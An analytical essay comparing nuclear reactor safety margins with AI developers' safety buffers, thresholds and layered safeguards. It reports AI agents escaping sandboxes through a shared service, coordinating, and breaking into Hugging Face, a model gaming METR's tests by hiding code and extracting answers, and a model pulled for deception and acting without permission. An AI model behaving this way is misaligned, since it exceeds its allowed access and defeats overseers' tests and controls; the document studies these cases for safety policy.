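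The NRC also plans to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which led the opposition to relying on containment accident pressure. A rule published on 17 November would remove language allowing the Commission to refer license amendments to the committee. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The Commission could still request specific reviews, but the committee would probably see fewer requests to relax a margin.

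According to FedScoop, NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The margin test depends heavily on reviewers who can tell a well-supported limit from a poorly supported one, so losing experienced staff could weaken the requirement even if its wording stays the same.

The July 2026 proposal, which was still not final in November, would do more to change the requirements themselves. According to Power Magazine, Chairman Nieh had told reporters that the Commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. Either date would be after the deadline in the order. The NRC's list of major changes includes neither 10 CFR 50.69 nor 50.48(c).

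The proposal would let owners seek alternatives to fixed limits without an exemption, so they would no longer have to show special circumstances. The same would apply to deviations from the general design criteria. Nieh has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". The NRC would still review the technical case for each alternative, so owners would need evidence that the new limit is safe.

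Owners deciding which changes need approval could use CDF and LERF only to judge whether a change makes accidents or equipment failures more likely. The NRC says this would not "replace or supplant the deterministic licensing basis". It has not proposed removing the criterion on barrier limits, so an owner would still need approval to raise such a limit, even if CDF were low.

The proposal would also change which accidents require a margin. Reviewers have traditionally taken the list of design basis accidents from a manual written for large water-cooled reactors. The NRC would instead sort events largely by how often they are expected to begin, using thresholds in new guidance. Rarer events would count as beyond the design basis, so owners could analyze them less pessimistically and would not have to rely only on safety-related equipment for them. Some events might drop out of the analysis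 as not credible.

Suppose the threshold were once in 10,000 years, and analysts revised the expected frequency of a certain pipe break from once in 8,000 years to once in 12,000. The owner would no longer have to show that the plant could survive the break under the most pessimistic assumptions. The requirement for that margin would no longer apply, so the owner would not have to justify a smaller one. An estimated frequency would determine where margins matter, as it does under the OECD agency's method.

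The NRC replies that it already regulates some rare events this way, including a total loss of alternating current power, and that the approach has proved adequate in practice. The existing rules for those events would stay. The NRC also chose to use how often an event begins, which does not require a full PRA. Estimating this frequency takes fewer assumptions than estimating a CDF, but for a break that has never happened the estimate is still partly a judgement. The new definitions would be mandatory for future applicants and optional for owners of existing plants.

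### Risk figures in other countries

In Finland, the design of a new plant has to meet two risk limits. The builder has to show a CDF below 1 in 100,000 per year and a frequency of large releases below 5 in 10 million per year. Even if the design meets both, the regulator also requires deterministic analyses showing that the plant stays within its safety limits in prescribed accidents.

British inspectors use an upper and a lower figure for each type of risk. For a member of the public's yearly chance of dying from an accident at a nuclear site, these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Inspectors expect a new plant to do better than the upper figure, and below the lower one they generally do not spend time seeking further reductions. But the owner's legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable continues below both figures. If a cheap flood wall would clearly help, the owner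 cannot refuse to build it just because the PRA result is good.

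## Margins in AI rules and company safety frameworks

Guidance for developers of advanced AI now calls for safety margins too. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, uses the term in its Safety and Security chapter. This chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, AI systems that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

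The EU's AI Act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. A company may show that it complies by following the Code of Practice or by other means, much as a reactor owner may use a method other than Regulatory Guide 1.174. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

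Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

### The margin in the EU Code

The margin appears in Measure 4.1 of the chapter, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A company that signs the Code first divides each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might be explaining textbook material, and the next guiding a beginner through the laboratory work. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company then uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin in that decision.

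The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

| Uncertainty about | The Code's examples | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | The model improves after the assessment | The developer later connects the model to new software tools |
| The assessment | Tests fail to bring out the model's full ability; similar assessments were inaccurate in the past | Attackers find better instructions than the testers used |
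| Safeguards | Someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them | A user finds a wording that gets past a filter |

This list includes more than uncertainty in the analysis and the data, the only kinds that Regulatory Guide 1.174 mentions in its margin test. A reactor owner who later wants to raise the reactor's power has to justify the new level separately. But an AI developer may improve a model every few weeks, so the Code's margin has to cover some improvement in advance.

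The Code does not specify how large the margin must be or how to calculate it. The company chooses the size, and describes and justifies its acceptance criteria in a written safety framework. It also reports details of the margins to the EU's AI Office for each model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies set their own level of acceptable risk but have to define their criteria in advance. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also calls for "appropriate safety margins" in its template for such frameworks.

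A favorable risk estimate cannot replace the margin. A separate measure requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the company must still include a margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate may be as rough as "moderate", which would make it a poor substitute for a margin.

However, the margin is part of the decision on acceptable risk, whereas Principle 3 of the NRC's guide is a separate condition. A company may also add risk estimates to its tier definitions. Suppose a tier begins at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the company wants to stay ten times below that. If it estimates the chance at 1 in 200,000, it has that margin only if the estimate is right. This is what the IAEA calls a "probabilistic safety margin". A margin in capabilities would depend less on risk estimates, and the Code requires companies to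 define tiers by capability, whatever else they add. But a company could still cite a low risk estimate to justify a very small margin.

The AI Office therefore has to judge whether each margin is appropriate, and needs staff who can do so. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting asked for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Outsiders can contribute little to judging the margins, because companies give the full reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

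### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Several developers have their own frameworks, which set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

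The first version also specified the size of its buffer. Anthropic measured it in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. A model was supposed to have at most one-sixth of the effective compute at which it might reach the threshold. Anthropic repeated its tests after each fourfold increase, so a model that had just passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5.

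In practice the company could not show that it had this buffer. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold distance. The company relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the danger minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

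Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 and after that had to make only informal estimates of how further growth would affect a model's abilities. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" for confident predictions about the right size for the buffer. That is a fair reason to doubt the number six, but it also calls for a larger buffer by the reasoning of reactor regulators, who leave a gap below the onset of damage because they don't know exactly where it begins. Until 2026 the policy kept a condition without a number. Version 2.2 allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

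Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, requires no fixed-size buffer. One of its thresholds is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that probably caused AI progress to double in speed. The company notes that thresholds that apply earlier, with milder safeguards, might be sensible, but does not set any for this one. Separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy, so Anthropic's EU framework may contain a margin that the policy lacks.

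The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may then develop or release. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve the assessment. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

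Anthropic promises that if it clearly leads in developing a model beyond the research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A reactor owner could not drop a pressure limit just because a neighboring plant had none. Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer, and if a careful company stops, careless ones may continue. This argument is stronger for AI than for reactors, because a reactor's margin protects people nearby whatever other owners do. But the condition also makes the safeguard depend on the company's own assessment of its rivals.

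The policy leaves Anthropic free to be more cautious than it requires. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and other safeguards. He attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to any incident. Two weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to the Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026).

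### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared company frameworks with the Code's rule on acceptable risk, and its *Indicator Risk Governance* did the same for decisions on whether to proceed. At that time, OpenAI used version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind used version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

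OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. At "High" capability, a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds for its tests, which effectively serve as a buffer by flagging a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

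| Framework | Buffer below the threshold | Published size | Who decides whether to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None required | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
| OpenAI, version 2 | None required | None | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Alert thresholds | No general figure | Internal governance bodies |

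In all three companies, the people who can accept a smaller safety margin, or none, work for the developer or sit on bodies that govern it. This is like a nuclear plant's owner approving its own change, which the NRC allows only within strict limits.

### Buffers and precautionary classification

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a threshold because they cannot rule out that a model has reached it. This precautionary classification differs from a buffer, which requires action at a set distance below the threshold even if everyone agrees that the model is below it.

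Suppose safeguards are required at a threshold test score of 100, and a developer keeps a 30-point buffer below that threshold. A model that certainly scores between 75 and 85 has entered the buffer, but it does not need a precautionary classification because it is clearly below 100. Another model has an estimated score of 60, but its true score could be between 20 and 110. Its estimate is below the buffer, yet the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

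OpenAI has been precautionary in classifying its models' hacking ability. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began giving selected customers access two days later.

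The classification of Astra brought stronger controls more than three weeks before OpenAI confirmed the level. But some internal work had already begun without those controls and had to stop. A buffer below Critical might have required the controls earlier, when the company still believed its models were safely below the threshold.

A precautionary classification also works only if the developer knows how uncertain its tests are. If the testers of the second model had wrongly concluded that its score was between 55 and 65, they would have ruled out that it had reached the threshold and taken no action. A buffer would protect against some overconfidence, but a 30-point buffer would not have been enough for a model whose true score was 110 and whose estimated score was 60. A developer can use both methods, since the classification adjusts to known uncertainty and the buffer leaves room for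 errors in estimating it.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to analyse the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This promise worked like a buffer because its trigger was fixed at a level the company believed to be below the threshold, although nobody had measured how far below.

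### Nuclear terms applied to AI

The nuclear vocabulary fits AI only in part:

| Nuclear term | Nearest counterpart in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety variable, such as cladding temperature | A measured ability, such as a test score | Fairly well, though the link from score to harm is much weaker |
| Safety limit | Capability threshold | Partly, because many thresholds are near the point where danger begins |
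| Load | What attackers, or the model itself, could attempt with its abilities | Poorly, because attackers choose their methods |
| Strength | How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards | Poorly, because one discovery can remove most of it |
| Onset of damage | The ability at which a catastrophe becomes likely | No good counterpart |

A test score is a proxy for harm, as cladding temperature is for a radioactive release. Engineers know from experiments roughly how hot the cladding can get before it becomes brittle, but AI developers have no comparable experiments linking a score on biology questions to the chance of an epidemic, so they have to rely mostly on argument.

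A reactor's safety limit leaves a gap before damage begins, but a capability threshold may leave little or none. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons when it lets a well-funded team do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Such a model could already be dangerous if its safeguards failed. Operating at that threshold would be more like running fuel cladding at the temperature where it starts to break than at the 1204 °C limit. A buffer below the threshold is therefore more important for AI than the room a reactor owner leaves below a limit.

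Load and strength are harder to translate to AI. The size of a pipe break does not depend on where the containment is weakest, but attackers look for the weakest safeguard, so the average attack is a poor guide to the worst one. Strength also has no settled unit. A developer might count the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model, that is, to get past its restrictions. If it takes 500 hours, the safeguards look strong, but once the expert posts the method online, the next person may need five minutes, which is a cliff-edge effect. Engineers also cannot use the formula for margin to damage, because it subtracts load from strength, and a test score cannot be subtracted from a number of hours.

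An AI company can attack its own filters thousands of times and repair them afterwards, whereas a nuclear containment is too expensive to burst repeatedly. Such testing finds many weaknesses. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But the tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried, just as a PRA covers only the accidents that its analysts thought to include.

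Defense in depth carries over to AI better. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers against misuse: access controls, filters that check requests and answers immediately, monitors that analyze them afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and repairing jailbreaks. These layers can share weaknesses. Anthropic suggested using a small Claude model as the first monitor and a larger one for closer analysis. A disguised request that fools one Claude model might well fool another, which would be a common-cause failure.

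AI also has a measurement problem that reactors don't, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. Such sudden changes would weaken any buffer measured in computing power. If ability stays flat through a fivefold increase in computing power and then jumps, even a sixfold buffer based on smooth growth would provide less safety than it appears to.

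### A 32-hour threshold

The following illustration uses an invented threshold to show how a buffer could work. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs.

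Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards before its models reach a horizon of 32 hours. Ability doubles between one test and the next, and the tests understate it by a factor of 1.5. The developer should then act when a test shows:

32 ÷ (2 × 1.5) ≈ 11 hours

A model with a measured horizon of 11 hours has an actual horizon of about 16 hours. By the next test, it or its successor could reach 32 hours.

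The size of the buffer depends on how often and how well the developer tests. If ability doubles every four months, the results are:

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Tests understate ability by | Act when a test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.1 times | 15 hours |
| 8 months | 4 times | 1.5 times | 5 hours |

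In the third row, the developer has improved its tests and can safely use some of the old buffer, as a reactor owner can after installing a more accurate power meter. The improvement has to be real, though, and a test of AI ability is much harder to calibrate than a flow meter.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are ready. If they take another four months to build and ability keeps doubling, the developer has to start at about 5 hours instead of 11. It could also stop improving its models while it builds the safeguards, as Anthropic did when it postponed training. A developer willing to pause needs a smaller buffer.

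### METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR had never detected so much cheating in a public model tested with its standard setup. In some tasks the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

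| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability at the tasks themselves, though skill at cheating is relevant to some dangers, such as a model evading its developer's controls.

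The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while the buffer in the illustration covers a factor of 3. Under that rule, all three readings would require action, because even the lowest, 11.3 hours, is slightly above the trigger. On the lowest reading, the developer would have until about the next test to install its safeguards, but on the other two they would already be overdue.

The exceedance probability varies just as widely. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with separate spreads above and below the estimate, METR's usual method gives about a 5 percent chance that the true horizon is above 32 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raises the chance to about 80 percent. These are rough calculations from figures METR itself does not trust, but they show that neither interval accounts for uncertainty about how to score the test.

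A larger buffer would not be practical. To cover a 24-fold error as well as one doubling, the developer would have to act at 40 minutes, long before most models came near the threshold. It would be better to write tasks that are harder to cheat on, or to use other evidence. METR did the latter, concluding from other test results that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend in AI that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

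That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on judgement about several kinds of evidence rather than a measured distance from a limit. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but cautions that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR finds some reassurance in misbehavior that testers can see, because it suggests that they would notice worse misbehavior. If testers saw much less misbehavior in a later model, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. A cleaner test result alone would therefore not show that the developer had a larger safety margin.

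## Should AI rules require margins that a risk estimate cannot waive?

The EU Code lets each developer choose the size of its margin and treats the margin as part of the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. A stricter rule would copy the structure of Regulatory Guide 1.174. A developer could train, use or release a model only if it met two conditions:

1. It shows that the estimated risk is acceptable.
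2. It keeps the margins stated in the rules, together with several independent layers of protection.

A developer that lacked a required margin or layer could not go ahead, however low its risk estimate. It could ask for a smaller margin based on evidence about whatever the margin covers, such as a more accurate test, but not on the grounds that the estimated risk was low.

The nuclear argument for such a rule applies to AI only if AI risk estimates also omit failures, the omitted failures could pose more risk than the estimates include, and margins and layers of protection guard against some of those failures.

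### What AI risk models leave out

Analysts have begun to build probabilistic risk assessments for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M. borrow the method from nuclear power and aerospace in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Analysts start from features of a system, such as its abilities and knowledge, and model the chains of events that connect them to harm. They then combine the evidence into absolute estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for a similar purpose and applies them to cyberattacks that use AI. It favors numbers partly because a forecast that a model will increase attacks by 10 percent is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that it will increase them "significantly."

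These methods are new, and most developers do not yet use them. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and frequently make no serious attempt to cover the ways a system could cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop of 22 experts, finds that established probabilistic methods have "limited utility" for the most advanced AI. Laws and international commitments call for risk assessments but largely do not specify the method, so two developers could report the same figure after modeling different dangers.

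Some gaps in risk estimates are inherent to AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that there is little data from past incidents and that experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might want to misuse them. A developer estimating the risk from terrorists can therefore see that information is missing but cannot supply it alone.

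Tests do not catch every important failure either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on those failures, which is how a risk model ought to improve, but the failures had to happen first. Risk figures are, if anything, more prone to omit important failures for AI than for reactors.

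### How far an estimate could be wrong

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the company's risk model is badly wrong, and that the true increase would then be 1 percent. Ord and colleagues' formula adds 0.1 percent for this possible error, ten times the increase the company accepted.

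Both inputs are guesses, but a 10 percent chance of serious error does not seem high for a method that specialists are still developing. As with reactors, the error term matters much less if the estimated risk is already large.

Reactor owners can use decades of experience with similar plants to limit the error term somewhat. AI developers get less help from their records, because a new model may do things that no earlier model could. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. An analyst estimating the frequency of such attacks from past years would have gotten zero.

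### The Hugging Face intrusion

To measure how well several models could hack, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It relied heavily on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, found weaknesses in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. They used the service to message each other and reach the internet. Many of their tasks may have been impossible, as no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

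Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the unauthorized channel, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Each sandbox was nominally a separate barrier, but they all depended on the same service. This was a common-cause failure, made worse because an agent that found a way out could tell the others, which a diesel generator cannot do.

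Other layers might have caught the agents sooner. OpenAI later ran an automatic reviewer from its products on records of the incident, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI ran these tests itself after the incident, and they do not show how the agents would have behaved with a reviewer watching them at the time. But they suggest that OpenAI had useful protections it was not using. It had a good reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from hacking during a hacking test, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that lets the test continue and alerts staff if an agent leaves its sandbox.

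OpenAI also had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the channel |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing the shared service | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service fail | OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
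| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the intrusion the next day |

On 27 June the staff in effect judged that the risk of continuing was acceptable. Under the proposed rule, that judgement would not have been enough, because the agents' isolation was a required layer and was no longer intact. The staff could have applied such a rule, because they had already traced the activity to agents misusing the service. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

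After the intrusion, the company concluded in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and called for multiple, overlapping and independent controls, an approach a nuclear regulator would recognize. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access.

### Whether safeguards fail together

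Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. The top and bottom rows below are their figures, and the middle row is an added case:

| How the failures are related | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 10 billion |
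| A tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten | 1 in 100 |
| All ten always fail together | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, the ten techniques together are no better than a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time.

Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques for making models behave as intended with seven general ways such techniques can fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures, though they also differ notably. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers and having two models debate in front of a human judge both depend on people recognizing a good answer. A model whose work was too advanced for people to assess could undermine both techniques at once.

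Their analysis is theoretical and covers only techniques that shape the model itself. They leave out monitoring and limits on access, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from those techniques. The analysis is therefore evidence against relying on several kinds of training, but it provides little evidence about combining training with containment and monitoring.

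A regulator that required independent layers would need a way to check that they are independent, such as testing two monitors on the same disguised harmful actions. Suppose each monitor misses 10 out of 100. If their failures are unrelated, about one action should get past both. If eight do, the second monitor adds very little. The test covers only the kinds of action that somebody thought to try, but it is much better than counting the layers.

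A second monitor's independence can also matter more than its accuracy. Suppose the first monitor misses 10 percent of the actions it should catch. If the second misses only 5 percent, but the first misses all of those too, 5 percent go undetected. A second monitor that misses 30 percent, for reasons unrelated to the first's failures, would leave only 3 percent undetected.

### What a margin in ability protects against

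A margin in a test score protects against fewer failures than spare strength in a containment structure does, because the score margin covers only the ability that the test measures.

Many dangers come from a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes continued tasks without asking permission. A limit on ability would not have revealed either problem. A margin in a hacking score also would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, unless it had led OpenAI to strengthen the sandboxes in which it measured that score.

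Several safeguards may stop working at about the same level of model ability. For example, if human judges can no longer follow a model's work, every technique that relies on them becomes weaker. A risk estimate can omit this important kind of failure, but a margin in ability does protect against it. Nobody knows at what level the safeguards would stop working, so there is a case for keeping models some distance below where that might happen.

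OpenAI has made a related proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system that shared human intentions could escape control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set limit. For the first limit, the evidence would concern whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as abilities grow.

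The nuclear argument therefore strongly supports requiring independent layers of protection for AI, because AI risk estimates omit a great deal and a well-chosen second layer can catch many kinds of failure. It gives weaker support to requiring a margin in a test score, which guards against fewer of the omitted failures.

### Objections to the rule

AI has no physical damage point from which to measure a margin. Developers could use risk models to choose a threshold instead, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but the margin would then depend on the estimate it is supposed to check. If analysts overlooked a way to misuse the AI model, they would underestimate the risk and set the threshold too high.

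The objection is largely right about test scores. Koessler and colleagues reduce the problem by also letting expert judgement and principles such as redundancy influence the threshold, so that an error in the risk model does not pass directly into it. Other quantities have a clearer point of failure. An alert, for example, fails if it comes too late to prevent harm. After the intrusion, OpenAI aimed to raise alerts within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July, about three days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the break-in, so a response within an hour would have left plenty of time. More capable agents would leave less time, but developers could measure how much by staging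 attacks.

Fixed margins might also entrench poor measures. OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use such techniques to improve its model and still appear to keep its full margin. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

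Risk estimates are open to the same abuse. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that the methods are uncertain enough to make those estimates look plausible. A developer that had to satisfy both an estimate and a margin would at least have to distort both. OpenAI's proposal also makes the limits adjustable, which reduces the danger of being stuck with a bad measure but gives developers a reason to lobby for looser limits.

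The same worry applies to requiring layers of protection. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk thresholds is that companies can find their own ways to reduce risk, so regulators do not lock in safeguards that may soon be out of date. A layer requirement can preserve most of this freedom if it describes what each layer has to do. For example, the rule "An independent system must be able to detect and stop the model" would still apply if the technology changed, while a rule that named a particular kind of monitor might not.

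Cost is a more serious objection. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and Help Net Security reports that the stricter security has caused significant costs and delays to research. If a company spends $100 million a year running monitored models, the monitoring costs it $20 million. If that monitoring removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, it pays for itself when the disaster would cost more than $20 billion. A severe epidemic would cost far more, but many ordinary misuses would cost far less, so the requirement should apply to models that could contribute to very large harms.

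Burdensome safeguards can also defeat their purpose. Dung and Mai count unwillingness to accept such burdens among the general ways safety techniques fail. They point out that a proposal to limit AI to its 2010 capabilities would be safe, but many developers would ignore it. A very wide margin could similarly move work to companies or countries that do not apply it. OpenAI argues that common standards would spare careful companies a competitive disadvantage, but this holds only against competitors bound by those standards.

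The last objection is that the rule would be unnecessary, because nobody will use an AI risk estimate to waive a margin if nobody trusts such estimates. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies did not appear to have set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

However, people also waive protections on the basis of informal estimates, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Numerical estimates will probably carry more weight as methods improve. By the time the NRC issued its guide to using PRAs for license changes, most reactor owners had a PRA and hoped to use it to relax requirements. AI regulators could settle the question before developers have a financial interest in a particular answer.

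### Four possible designs

Regulators could turn these arguments into rules in several ways:

| Design | Can a low risk estimate excuse a missing margin or layer? | Who can allow an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict double condition | No | Nobody, short of changing the rule |
| Presumption that an outsider can lift | No, but other evidence can | An outside reviewer |
| Estimates that inform decisions | It can help to | The developer, and sometimes a regulator |
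| Safety case with no margin rule | Yes, if the argument persuades the reviewers | Usually the developer's own managers |

A strict double condition is the easiest to enforce and the hardest for a developer to argue against in a particular case. The objection about poor measures also applies to it most strongly, because a developer with excellent evidence that a margin is too wide would still have to wait for a new rule.

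A presumption would apply the stated margins and layers unless an outside reviewer accepts evidence that a particular one is unnecessary. This is closest to the NRC's practice, and it works only if the reviewer has enough access and power. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the copy of their introduction in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

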